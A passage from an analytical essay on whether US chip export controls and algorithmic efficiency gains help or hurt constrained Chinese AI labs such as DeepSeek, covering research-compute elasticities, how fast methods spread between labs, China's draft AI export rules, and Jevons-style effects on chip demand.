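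The legal supply was large. DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that DeepSeek's founder also ran. 暗涌Waves' *The Madness of High-Flyer* (2023) describes how the fund built a computer with 1,100 AI chips for about 200 million yuan, and two years later spent 1 billion yuan on another with about 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips. DeepSeek had this second computer before the controls began in October 2022. Chinese companies could still buy the H800 for a year after that. The policy analyst Gregory Allen told a congressional committee that Nvidia's total sales to China in that year were more than $9 billion, though no exact figures exist for the H800.

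DeepSeek introduced latent attention, its method for reducing the memory a model needs, in May 2024. That was only seven months after the rule that ended H800 sales, and the company still had its existing chips. Heim and Huang suggest that "the path to using fewer chips" may start with having many more, because finding efficient methods takes a lot of trial and error. This is plausible, but they give no count of DeepSeek's experiments. The timing doesn't rule out induced innovation either, since a company that expects a shortage has reason to prepare for it.

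DeepSeek's clearest cases of induced innovation are its workarounds for the H800's slow links, which engineers with unrestricted chips would have had less reason to write. But DeepSeek's largest savings came from methods that work on any chip, so every lab had a reason to develop them.

RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), a commentary that Heim co-wrote, argues that American companies also have fixed budgets for compute and constantly work on getting more from them, for example by building small, cheap versions of their models. Larger budgets strengthen this incentive, because a method that saves 10 percent is worth $1 billion a year to a company that spends $10 billion on compute, but only $100 million to one that spends $1 billion. American labs are also short of chips. Azhar and Petrovic report that Microsoft and Anthropic have both said that insufficient compute cost them revenue.

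RAND adds that if scarcity produced better methods, startups with few chips would lead the field. That refutes only the claim that less compute is always better. A moderate shortage could still help a lab that already had thousands of chips. Most startups also lack money, data and experienced researchers, which could keep them from leading even if scarcity did help.

### What Liang Wenfeng has said

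Both sides can quote DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, who discussed the chip embargo and a fourfold disadvantage in a July 2024 interview, translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*. If he was right about the disadvantage, almost two years of controls had not yet made Chinese methods more efficient than American ones.

By 2026 Liang's account had changed, according to minutes of a meeting between him and investors. Zhang reported on the minutes that July in *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*, though neither Liang nor DeepSeek had confirmed that they were authentic. According to the minutes, Liang attributed every difference from the United States in talent, models and applications to compute. He put DeepSeek 12 to 18 months behind the leading American companies and said it had achieved comparable results with about one-twentieth of their compute.

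Any lab would get part of that twentyfold saving just by building its model later. If the compute needed to match a given model falls fourfold a year, a lab 12 to 18 months behind needs between a quarter and an eighth of the original compute. DeepSeek's own methods would then account for a saving of 2.5 to 5 times. At Epoch AI's tenfold rate, they would account for a twofold saving at most and possibly none. The comparison is rough because it is unclear from the minutes which American compute Liang meant.

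Money had also become a constraint. DeepSeek had just raised more than 50 billion yuan, about $7.4 billion, in its first outside funding round. It had the equivalent of about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips, most of which had arrived in the previous two months. Liang said that even if the company spent all the new money on compute, it could not afford to train a model as large as the biggest American ones, which he thought used about 800 billion parameters for each token. Some of DeepSeek's compute shortage would therefore remain even if Washington lifted the controls.

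The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting*, also unconfirmed, contains a version of Hicks's argument. In it, Liang predicts that DeepSeek will keep a cost advantage over American companies because they don't have to cut costs and so never learn how. He also says that exploratory research needs ideas and very few chips. Liang was speaking to potential investors, who would be attracted to a frugal company whose main shortage is chips.

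Lin Junyang, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, has described how chip scarcity both hinders and helps Chinese labs. *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models*, a discussion summary by Geopolitechs, reports him saying that these labs use most of their compute to deliver current projects, while companies such as OpenAI have plenty of chips to explore future designs. But he also thought the shortage forced Chinese teams to optimize in ways they otherwise would not.

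### Researchers and compute as inputs to discovery

How much a shortage of chips slows discovery depends on how easily researchers can make up for it. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, treat research as a form of production. Its inputs are compute for experiments, K, and the work of researchers, L, and its output is an improvement in algorithmic efficiency, A:

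rate of improvement in A = θ × A^φ × F(K, L)^λ

F combines the two inputs into total research effort. The other symbols describe how productive that effort is (θ), whether new ideas get easier or harder to find as methods improve (φ), and how much researchers duplicate one another's work (λ).

The key property of F is its elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. If it is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and good researchers can make up for missing experiments by choosing the remaining ones more carefully. If it is below 1, the inputs are complements, and extra researchers soon lack the compute to test their ideas. Assuming both inputs have equal weight, the table shows the consequences for a lab with as many researchers as its rival but one-eighth of the research compute.

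| Elasticity | Small lab's research effort | Researchers it needs to match its rival |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 48% of its rival's | 2.4 times as many |
| 1 | 35% | 8 times as many |
| 0 | 12.5% | No number is enough |

Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute from 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year. If researchers and compute are good substitutes, a company should shift strongly toward compute when it becomes cheaper relative to salaries. These companies did, increasing compute per employee by about 2.58 percent when salaries rose by 1 percent relative to the price of compute, so the estimated elasticity is 2.58.

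A lab that trains huge models may need to test its ideas at nearly the same scale, so a fixed quantity of compute allows fewer useful experiments as models grow. To account for this, Whitfill and Wu then replaced research compute with the number of experiments a lab could run with it at close to the size of its largest training runs. The estimated elasticity dropped to −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that adding researchers cannot make up for running fewer experiments.

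The estimates differ because the price of a calculation fell while the price of a large experiment rose. Compute became much cheaper relative to salaries, and labs spent a growing share of their money on it, which is consistent with compute being able to replace staff. But training runs grew so quickly that a nearly full-size experiment became more expensive relative to salaries. Labs still spent a growing share of their money on these experiments, which is consistent with the experiments being essential.

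Neither figure is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research compute, so they assumed it was one-third of training compute at every company in every year, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of full-size experiments in advance, and they acknowledge it could make the lower estimate "badly wrong". The higher estimate falls to 1.49 with data from 2020 onward, and to 0.89, just inside the range for complements, with a different method of calculating compute prices.

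An elasticity of 2.58 would support the substitution argument, because a constrained lab could make up for an eightfold shortage of compute by hiring 2.4 times as many researchers. An elasticity near zero would support the multiplier argument. In that version of the model, the relevant quantity is research compute divided by the compute used for a full training run. A lab with an eighth of its rival's compute can therefore run as many experiments as its rival if it also trains its models with an eighth of the compute. It runs an eighth as many only if it tries to match the size of its rival's models. A constrained lab can keep discovering methods by training smaller models, but it will have trouble finding methods whose gains appear only at large scale.

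### How much compute past discoveries took

Looking at individual discoveries avoids having to estimate an elasticity. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3. For each one, Barnett estimated how many operations the original researchers needed for their published experiments and how powerful their hardware was.

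Many of the discoveries took little compute. The experiments that introduced the Transformer used about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations on a single machine with eight chips, roughly one eighty-thousandth of the compute used to train V3. A quarter of the innovations needed almost no compute because they were faster ways of calculating the same result, so researchers could check them without training a whole model. Some of these still required many chips. Developing ZeRO, a technique for spreading a model's training across machines, took about 20 times as much hardware capacity as developing FlashAttention.

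Barnett then asked how many of these innovations researchers could have developed under a strict limit on compute. About half would have been possible with no more hardware than eight H100 chips, and about half with no more operations than OpenAI used to train GPT-2. He concluded that American export controls are unlikely to slow the discovery of better methods in rival countries. His finding supports the substitution argument's premise that labs with few chips can develop better methods, but not its premise that scarcity makes them develop more.

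Barnett's figures cover only successful experiments, however, and leave out failed attempts, the earlier work an innovation built on, and later tests of whether it still worked in a large model. Those later tests can take much more compute. Each of DeepSeek's two large test runs for 8-bit training used several thousand times as much as the original Transformer experiments. A lab can come up with an idea using very few chips but need thousands to learn which of its ideas to use in its next model. This may explain how Liang could call exploration cheap and still blame compute for every gap with the United States.

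The required compute is also growing, by about 2.5-fold a year among innovations that needed more than a negligible amount. If the trend continues, the median innovation in 2028 will take 10²⁴ operations, almost a third of V3's training compute, and about 1,000 H100 chips. DeepSeek could still run such experiments with the 20,000 chips that Liang described, but not many at once. Barnett thinks limits at that level might slow progress. His list excludes reinforcement learning and any unpublished methods of the leading American labs, which may require different amounts of compute.

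### When AI systems do the research

So far, researchers have meant people. China has many skilled engineers and the chip controls do not limit their number, so a constrained lab can at least try to replace missing chips with additional staff. That becomes harder when AI systems do the research, because the additional researchers also run on chips. Whitfill and Wu include this possibility in their model:

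research labor = H + (A × K_inf) / c

H is the number of human researchers, K_inf is the compute available for running models, and c is the compute needed to run one AI researcher. The table applies the formula to two labs that each employ 1,000 people. One has eight times as much compute as the other and can at first run 8,000 AI researchers, while the other can run 1,000.

| Stage | Large lab | Small lab | Ratio |
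|---|---|---|---|
| People only | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 to 1 |
| People and AI researchers | 9,000 | 2,000 | 4.5 to 1 |
| After a shared fourfold gain in efficiency | 33,000 | 5,000 | 6.6 to 1 |

In the earlier examples, a shared gain multiplied everyone's compute equally and left the ratio between the labs unchanged. Here the same kind of gain widens the gap in research labor, because it multiplies the number of AI researchers but not the number of human researchers. With further gains, the ratio of research labor approaches the eightfold difference in chips.

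*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) examines whether AI research by AI systems could keep accelerating with a fixed number of chips and people. In its model, capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is the amount of research a unit of compute produces on those tasks. Research keeps accelerating only if both improve fast enough, because the tasks that still need people limit the gains from efficiency alone, while improving only capability spreads a fixed supply of AI labor over more and more tasks.

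Each condition requires a rate of return above 1, and acceleration continues only if both are met. A return of 1 on efficiency means that doubling all the research done so far doubles efficiency. Tadepalli's main estimates are 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for capability, with wide margins of error. In simulations that varied the inputs, both returns exceeded 1 in 49 percent of cases, a figure Tadepalli warns against reading as a probability. Efficiency was the tighter limit in 80 percent of cases.

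Tadepalli's proof implies that research output eventually becomes proportional to a lab's stock of chips when efficiency is the tighter limit, and to the number of human researchers when capability is the tighter limit. In most of the simulations, then, a lab with eight times the chips would end up producing about eight times as much research as a rival with the same technology, which supports the multiplier argument. But if progress can accelerate with a fixed stock of chips, cutting off new supplies will not stop a constrained lab from improving its methods, which supports the other side. A lab with more chips would still improve faster.

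The model includes only the compute that runs AI researchers, not the compute they need for experiments. How much they need depends partly on their judgment, because an AI researcher that picks the most informative experiments first needs fewer of them.

To that extent, better thinking can replace compute, as the substitution argument holds. Suppose an AI model chooses experiments so well that a lab using it needs only half as much compute to make the same discovery. If only the constrained lab has such a model, an eightfold shortage of experimental compute effectively shrinks to fourfold. If only the large lab has it, the shortage effectively grows to 16-fold. Unless the constrained lab can use its rival's model for its own research, the second case seems more likely as long as its own models trail, because the ability to choose experiments well comes with the model.

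## How quickly efficiency gains spread between labs

The multiplier argument assumes that better methods spread. If they spread slowly, the lab that finds them first stays more efficient until the others catch up. That lab could be a constrained one or its better-equipped rival, so it matters how long the delay lasts and which side finds the methods first.

### Papers, code, people and rediscovery

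Readers of a paper still have to build and test the method it describes, but published weights and code save them much of that work. Jin and colleagues give the example of vLLM, a free program for serving models that began at the University of California, Berkeley. Its memory management lets a chip handle two to four times as many requests with similar waiting times, and any lab can get that gain by installing the program.

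People also carry methods between labs. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), trade secret law does not cover the general knowledge and skill that employees take to a new job, and 47 percent of top AI researchers in 2022 had studied in China as undergraduates. That figure indicates how closely the American and Chinese research communities overlap, but it does not measure how many secrets pass between them. A RAND report on protecting such secrets notes that a company can keep a model's weights on a guarded server, while its methods are scattered through code, documents, messages and people's memories. A conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal a method.

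Labs can also work out a method themselves once they know it exists. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* compares this to the four-minute mile, because after one lab succeeds, others know the effort will be worthwhile. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, despite limited public information.

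### How long adoption took

The table gives release dates for three methods that DeepSeek published and one that OpenAI kept secret. GRPO (group relative policy optimization) is a form of reinforcement learning that grades each practice answer against the model's other answers to the same problem, so developers don't need to train a second model as a judge.

| Method | First appearance | Later adoption | Delay |
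|---|---|---|---|
| Latent attention | DeepSeek-V2, May 2024 | Moonshot's Kimi K2, July 2025 | 14 months |
| Latent attention | DeepSeek-V2, May 2024 | Z.ai's GLM-5, February 2026 | 21 months |
| GRPO | DeepSeekMath, February 2024 | Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math, September 2024 | 7 months |
| GRPO | DeepSeekMath, February 2024 | Mistral's Magistral, June 2025 | 16 months |
| DeepSeek's sparse attention | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, September 2025 | Z.ai's GLM-5, February 2026 | 5 months |
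| Large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning | OpenAI's o1-preview, September 2024 | Preview of DeepSeek-R1, November 2024 | 2 months |

Azhar and Petrovic consider latent attention the clearest example of Chinese labs learning from one another, and say it spread in about a year. That timing roughly fits Kimi K2 but not GLM-5. But release dates overstate how long a lab took to learn of a method. A developer can hardly change a model's attention mechanism without training a new model, so it may understand a better mechanism long before it can use it. GRPO is used in a later stage of training and is easier to swap in.

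The method behind o1 has the shortest delay in the table, even though OpenAI did not publish it. DeepSeek had a head start because it had been using reinforcement learning on mathematics problems for at least seven months when OpenAI previewed o1. The two companies were probably developing similar methods, and o1 showed that this approach was worth a large investment.

Publication doesn't guarantee quick adoption either. Research on mixtures of experts had been published since at least 2017, but Meta's Llama models did not use them until April 2025. Several of the Chinese labs that Azhar and Petrovic visited accept a change only if it raises efficiency by at least 20 percent. The small multipliers that Amodei describes as common, at about 1.2, would barely meet that threshold.

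These examples are a biased sample, because a method used only by its inventor would not appear in such a table. None of them shows a leading American lab adopting another lab's method, which would be the most important evidence for the multiplier argument. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the designs of their best models, so outsiders cannot tell whether those models use latent attention.

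The indirect evidence is mixed. Jin and colleagues found that researchers at American companies refer to Chinese open models in their papers, with only a modest preference for American ones. American patents hardly mention Chinese models, which the team attributes partly to legal caution. A reference in a paper shows that someone at the company looked at the model, but the company may not have adopted anything from it.

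### What a delay is worth

Suppose efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, and one lab receives every improvement d years after the other. The lab that waits is then less efficient by a factor of

g^d

If efficiency improves fourfold a year, a six-month delay in getting new methods leaves a lab behind in efficiency by a factor of 2, and a 12-month delay by a factor of 4. The next table applies this calculation to the labs with 80 and 10 units of compute, assuming the small lab gets the methods late. The threefold yearly rate comes from RAND, the fourfold rate from Amodei and the tenfold rate from Epoch AI.

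| Yearly gain | No delay | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 8 to 1 | 14 to 1 | 24 to 1 |
| Fourfold | 8 to 1 | 16 to 1 | 32 to 1 |
| Tenfold | 8 to 1 | 25 to 1 | 80 to 1 |

When efficiency improves fourfold a year, getting new methods a year late hurts the small lab as much as losing three-quarters of its chips. The lab stays a factor of four behind as long as the delay and the rate do not change.

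If the large lab waits instead, the small lab gains by the same factors. If efficiency improves fourfold a year, the small lab would have to stay 18 months ahead on every improvement to cancel an eightfold shortage of chips. At tenfold a year, it would have to stay 11 months ahead. DeepSeek led Moonshot and Z.ai in latent attention by at least 14 months, but that was one method among many, and DeepSeek had published it.

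In *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of his 2024 *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that within a few years algorithmic breakthroughs would matter more than a cluster 10 or 100 times as large. He also wrote that a spy could pick them up at any San Francisco party. If efficiency improves fourfold a year, breakthroughs are worth a tenfold larger cluster only if they stay secret for 20 months, and a hundredfold larger one only if they stay secret for 40. His prediction therefore requires either much faster progress or much better security than he saw around him.

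### Who publishes and who doesn't

American and Chinese labs each make some of the discoveries. Heim and Huang wrote in January 2025 that DeepSeek shared its weights and detailed its methods, while Western companies were becoming more closed. American labs can therefore use Chinese methods as soon as they are published and add their own unpublished ones.

Suppose each of the two labs makes discoveries that double efficiency every year, which together produce the fourfold yearly gain. Each lab can publish its discoveries at once or keep them secret for 12 months.

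| | Small lab publishes at once | Small lab waits 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Large lab publishes at once | 8 to 1 | 4 to 1 |
| Large lab waits 12 months | 16 to 1 | 8 to 1 |

The bottom left cell is closest to the current situation. The large lab keeps its methods secret while the small lab publishes, which gives the large lab the same relative advantage as doubling its chips. If both labs keep their methods secret, the ratio returns to 8 to 1, but each has half the effective compute it would have if both published.

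Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, doubts that AI companies have much "secret sauce". Its *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* argues that open-weight models are not far behind closed ones, even though their developers have less compute and worse data. On Epoch AI's index of model capability, open-weight models have trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. If less compute and worse data explain most of that gap, secret methods can explain only a little of it. But some open-weight developers also train on the outputs of closed models, which can narrow the gap without revealing how those models were made.

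Secrecy would also weaken the "meek models" argument that small developers catch up because everyone shares the gains. Fogelson and colleagues acknowledge that small developers' models could improve much more slowly if leading companies kept their innovations to themselves.

### Know-how that copies slowly

Labs don't publish much of what makes them efficient. Redwood notes that even developers that release their weights usually keep the mix of their training data secret. In Patel and Han's small training runs, better text mattered more than better model design, so developers may be withholding the more valuable part of their methods. Redwood doesn't think this secrecy matters much, but it is considering what safety researchers can learn from working inside an AI company, not how efficiency gains spread.

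Code written for one kind of chip also needs rewriting for another. The investment analysts Dolphin Research report in Huxiu's *政策、竞争两头夹击，国模未来看昇腾？* (2026) that DeepSeek has rewritten its main Nvidia software for Huawei's Ascend chips and published the results. The new code gathers results from a model's experts at 347 gigabytes a second when the experts are spread over eight chips, but at 278 when they are spread over 128. Engineers will have to tune it for large clusters, and what they learn will be of little use to a lab with Nvidia chips. As Chinese labs rely more on Huawei, each side will be able to copy a smaller share of the other's engineering.

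Labs learn to run very large clusters mostly by running them, which a constrained lab has less chance to do. Huawei advertises an average of 300 hours between failures for 1,000 chips. Dolphin Research calculates that a cluster of 16,000 would therefore fail about every 19 hours, and the lab would need to find the fault, replace the chip and resume training each time. Nvidia clusters break down too, but their operators have built up recovery tools over years.

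Slow copying is an objection to the premise that efficiency gains spread to all labs, but it doesn't always help the people who raise it. DeepSeek's skill at getting the most out of 2,000 chips may be hard for an American company to imitate, but DeepSeek would find it at least as hard to learn how an American company keeps 100,000 chips busy, which it will need to know if it ever gets that many.

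### Can open labs improve faster?

Labs that publish their results can also learn faster as a group than labs that work alone. Large tests are expensive, and when one lab publishes a result, the others don't have to repeat the test. This matters especially in China, where many companies share a limited supply of chips.

Suppose eight open labs have one unit of compute each for experiments, and one secretive lab has eight units. If the open labs share everything and never duplicate a test, each learns from eight units' worth of experiments. The secretive lab also reads their papers, so it learns from 16 units' worth, twice as much as each open lab. If it couldn't read them, it would have no advantage. If the open labs didn't share at all, the secretive lab would learn from eight times as much as each of them. In this example, openness helps the constrained labs a great deal, even though their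 rival reads everything they publish.

Azhar and Petrovic saw something like this among Chinese labs. Xiaomi, for instance, built its MiMo-V2-Pro model with two efficiency techniques that DeepSeek had published in 2024. ByteDance, which has the most money, compute and users, is the main exception. Its example suggests that Chinese labs may publish less as they grow richer.

Outside developers add to the gains by adjusting open models for particular tasks. Jin and colleagues compared official releases with versions adapted from them and found that the best adaptations repeatedly matched or beat the originals on standard tests. This advantage shrank as models grew. Outside developers can improve a small model considerably, but they have a harder time improving one that took a great deal of compute to train.

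### New limits on both sides

American companies have been growing more secretive for years. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) reports that by early 2025 the leading ones were publishing fewer papers on their improvements. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) attributes the secrecy to commercial interests. Companies also hide their models' full reasoning from users to stop rivals from training on it. Dolphin Research reports that some people in the Chinese industry blame this for slower progress since the summer of 2026.

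Dolphin Research reports that the Department of Homeland Security published an order on October 20, 2026 that requires civilian federal agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and anything built on them. The order may discourage American software companies from using DeepSeek's models, but it doesn't stop American labs from reading DeepSeek's papers.

China proposed its own export controls on October 16, 2026. The draft covers 23 AI technologies, according to *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne. Exporting models with two trillion or more parameters, or with certain world-leading capabilities, could require a license. Chan (2026), in *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*, names Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max as models above that size. DeepSeek's V4-Pro, with 1.6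 trillion parameters, is below it. Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, lists two further criteria: using more than 10²⁶ computational operations, about ten times what V4-Pro took to pretrain, and ranking among the world's ten most capable models.

The draft treats the various ways of sharing a model very differently:

- Foreign customers could go on using restricted models through a website, an app or a paid connection to the company's servers.
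- Installing a restricted model on computers abroad would count as an export, with easier terms for a company's own overseas cloud.
- Publishing AI technology as open source would qualify for an automatic license, with approval almost as soon as the company files.
- Technology that is already public, through open releases or academic papers, would be exempt.

*商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (谢 and 黄, 2026), a report from the state news agency Xinhua, describes the last two provisions, which leave the main channels for spreading methods open. A Chinese lab would find it easier to give a very large model to the whole world than to license it to one foreign cloud company.

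The ministries took comments until November 15. In the meantime, companies must register before they export any of the listed technologies. This includes exports already under way, according to the announcement reprinted in Wallstreetcn's *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026). Yuyuan Tantian says that DeepSeek and MiniMax registered without difficulty in the first week and then went ahead with open releases and foreign licensing.

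A government that issues licenses automatically can stop issuing them. Catherine Thorbecke, a columnist, concludes in The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) that Beijing is making clear that it can shut off the flow, though it is not doing so. In July, Reuters reported that officials had talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models. If Beijing delayed Chinese methods from reaching foreign labs by a year, the ratio in the two-lab example would fall from 16 to 1 back to 8 to 1. But Chinese labs would also lose the benefit of one another's experiments, unless they could share results within China without publishing them.

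## Whether cheaper AI raises total demand for chips

Once every lab has adopted a better method, each can provide the same AI services with fewer chips. According to the multiplier argument, total demand for compute still rises. Satya Nadella predicted this in January 2025, and the investors who sold Nvidia's shares that month were in effect betting against it. Who was right depends mostly on how much more AI buyers purchase when its price falls.

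### Jevons on coal

Nadella's prediction repeats a claim that the English economist William Stanley Jevons made about coal. Jevons feared that Britain would run short of the cheap fuel its industry depended on. In *The Coal Question* (1865), he wrote that it was "wholly a confusion of ideas" to suppose that using fuel economically meant using less of it. He was answering the many people who expected more efficient engines and furnaces to solve the problem.

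Jevons explained this with blast furnaces. If ironmakers need less coal for each ton of iron, their profits rise and attract new capital. The price of iron then falls and demand for it grows. Eventually there are so many more furnaces that total coal use rises, even though each furnace burns less. He reported that Scottish ironworks had cut the coal needed per ton to less than a third of its former level, and that their total coal consumption had then grown tenfold.

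Efficiency also made new uses affordable. Thomas Savery's early steam engine wasted so much heat that it was too expensive to run, so few people used it and it burned hardly any coal in total. Within a century, engines were ten to fifteen times as efficient, and they were draining mines, supplying towns with water and driving factory machines.

Jevons made an exception for household fires, which burned about a third of Britain's coal. He thought most of the coal households saved would be left for later generations, presumably because a household wants only so much warmth.

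### What energy researchers found later

The rebound effect is the share of an expected saving that extra use cancels out. *The Rebound Effect and Energy Efficiency Policy* (Gillingham, Rapson and Wagner, 2015) gives the example of an air conditioner that should save 10 kilowatt-hours a year. If its owner responds by using one more kilowatt-hour, the rebound is 10 percent. When the rebound exceeds 100 percent, total use rises, which is called the Jevons effect.

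Partial rebound is common in energy use, but a full Jevons effect seems to be rare. Gillingham and colleagues found little support for it, though they considered the effects on whole economies poorly understood, especially where efficiency leads to further inventions. *Why 'rebound effects' may cut energy savings in half* (Brockway and Sorrell, 2021) summarizes a review of 33 studies of whole economies. The average rebound was 58 percent in the 21 studies that used a standard type of economic model and 71 percent in the 12 that used other methods. Only six of the 33 found a rebound of 100 percent or more.

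Rebound also grows over time, as people buy new equipment and businesses reorganize. *The economy-wide rebound effect and U.S. business cycles* (2025) cites a simulation in which a 5 percent improvement in energy efficiency led to a rebound of 30 percent in the short run and 50 percent in the long run. In 1936, John Maynard Keynes called Jevons's argument about coal "over-strained and exaggerated", according to *William Stanley Jevons and The Coal Question* (2014).

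### The condition for a Jevons effect

The price elasticity of demand, ε, is the percentage rise in the quantity bought when the price falls by 1 percent. Suppose that compute is the only cost of AI work, that sellers pass on all their savings, and that anyone can buy more chips at a constant price. If a new method lets each unit of compute do A times as much work, the price of that work falls to 1/A of its old level. Relative to before,

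work demanded = A^ε

Each piece of work now needs only 1/A as much compute, so

compute used = A^ε × (1/A) = A^(ε − 1)

Compute use therefore rises only if ε is greater than 1. When efficiency doubles and ε is 1.5, buyers want 2.83 times as much AI work, which takes 41 percent more compute than before. When ε is 0.5, they want only 1.41 times as much work, which takes 29 percent less compute.

When AI gets cheaper, people use more of it whether or not total demand for chips rises. A surge in the number of tokens processed does not prove a Jevons effect, because tokens measure the work done and not the chips needed to do it.

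Efficiency gains are less likely to raise total compute use when customers also pay for things other than compute. If compute makes up half the price of an AI service, a 1 percent gain in efficiency lowers the price by only half a percent. Total compute use then rises only if the price elasticity of demand is above 2.

### When buyers cannot get more chips

Export controls change the calculation, because a constrained country cannot buy more chips however much it wants them. With a fixed number of chips, a shared method that doubles efficiency doubles the amount of AI work available in that country. The price must fall far enough for buyers to take it all:

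price of AI work = A^(−1/ε)

Each chip does A times as much work at this lower price, so

value of each chip = A × A^(−1/ε) = A^(1 − 1/ε)

The table compares the two situations after efficiency doubles.

| Price elasticity of demand | Compute used, if chips are freely available | Value of each chip, if their number is fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | up 41% | up 26% |
| 1 | no change | no change |
| 0.5 | down 29% | down 50% |

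An elasticity of 1 is the dividing line in both columns. If demand is elastic (above 1), better methods make a chip shortage more costly, because each missing chip could have earned more. If demand is inelastic (below 1), better methods relieve the shortage. A constrained country's AI companies would then do twice as much work for half as much money, and their customers would benefit.

The incentive to evade the controls changes in the same way. Suppose a chip costs $20,000 on the open market but is worth $30,000 to a buyer in the constrained country, which leaves a smuggler $10,000 to cover risks and profit. If demand is elastic, doubling efficiency raises the chip's value to about $37,800 and the smuggler's margin to about $17,800. If demand is inelastic, the chip's value falls to $15,000, below the open-market price. Efficiency would then have made the controls irrelevant for commercial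 services, because nobody would smuggle chips to serve these customers and the country would not even want all the chips it was allowed to buy.

These figures assume that every company in the country adopts the method. If only one lab has it, the lab's extra output is too small to lower the market price much. Doubling the lab's efficiency then makes its chips almost twice as valuable to it, whatever the elasticity of total demand. A lab with unusually good methods therefore has a particularly strong reason to get more chips, which is another way private efficiency gains and chips are complements.

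The prices customers pay may not reflect the value of a chip. A company short of chips can keep prices low and ration access instead, as some Chinese services have done.

### Barnett's case for rising demand

Matthew Barnett (not the Barnett who listed 36 pretraining innovations) wrote the most careful early defense of Nadella's conclusion, in an essay published by Epoch AI. He thinks the comparison with energy is weak, though, because rebound varies widely between markets. For instance, more efficient use of water has often increased total consumption, while more efficient cars have mostly saved fuel.

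Barnett's argument depends on whether AI is a gross substitute for other goods and services, meaning that people spend a larger share of their money on AI when it becomes cheaper. This happens if the elasticity of substitution between AI and everything else is above 1. In the standard economic model of such choices, that is true exactly when the price elasticity of demand is also above 1, so Barnett's condition is the same as the earlier one.

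A technology can meet this condition and later stop meeting it, as computers did. The cost of computing fell more than a trillionfold between 1945 and 2006. American spending on computers rose from a negligible share of the economy in 1959 to about 1 percent in 2000, but then declined. Barnett put spending on all computing hardware at about 0.6 percent in early 2025. The share may have fallen because people had bought most of the computers they wanted, since a second phone, for example, adds little to the first.

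Barnett expects AI to be an exception to this pattern because it may be able to do most kinds of human work. Labor receives about 60 percent of American income, so if AI could replace human labor, spending on compute might grow a hundredfold from its 0.6 percent share. But he accepts that if progress stalls at the level of chatbots, nearly everyone will soon have a good one, and better methods will then mostly reduce the number of chips needed to run them.

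Jevons answered the same objection about coal in the second edition of *The Coal Question*. He conceded that existing uses would reach limits, since nobody can keep doubling the length of the railways, but thought that new uses of coal were "of an unlimited character". Both predictions therefore rely on people finding new uses faster than the old ones reach their limits. *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) makes a stronger claim about models that reason at length, which is that demand has no natural saturation point as long as more compute gives better answers. That is true only while the improvement is worth its price to the user.

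### Does efficiency encourage larger training runs?

Barnett also argues that better methods make large training runs more profitable, which is the performance effect. He notes that DeepSeek-V3's main innovations should keep working at very large scale, so they give labs a reason to train larger models than planned.

However, a method that improves a model for the same money justifies spending more only if it also raises the value of an additional chip. The next table shows how a fourfold gain in efficiency changes the most profitable amount of training compute under each of the three measures of performance from the earlier example of two labs. The calculation assumes that a lab can buy chips at a constant price and that every unit of improvement on a measure is worth a fixed sum. The exponent, 0.155, comes from the loss curve that Gundlach and colleagues used.

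| What the lab earns money from | Change in the most profitable amount of compute |
|---|---|
| Fewer errors per 100 steps | down 17% |
| More tasks solved, on Amodei's curve | no change |
| Longer tasks at even odds | up 29% |

On Amodei's curve, a tenfold increase in compute adds 20 points both before and after the efficiency gain. Additional chips are worth as much as before, so the lab has no reason to buy more or fewer. It buys more only if customers value long tasks or if later points are worth more than earlier ones.

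Competition can make a lab spend more even when customer demand alone would not justify it. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) models an industry in which a company's earnings depend on how its AI compares with its rivals', so each company has to keep investing to hold its position. A lab in this position risks falling behind if it keeps the savings from a better method, because its competitors may use theirs to train a stronger model.

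### Measured elasticities

Economists have begun to estimate the elasticity from actual purchases. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) uses data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to hundreds of models from many suppliers. The effect of price is hard to isolate because prices and sales both depend on quality. A good model can be both expensive and popular, and a simple comparison would then suggest that high prices barely reduce sales.

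To avoid this problem, the team looked at open models that several companies offer at different prices. Each company runs the same model, so differences in model quality cannot explain why one sells more than another. The team compared sales on the same day, adjusted for speed and for lasting differences between suppliers, and estimated an elasticity of 1.11. Without an adjustment for model quality, the estimate was 0.55.

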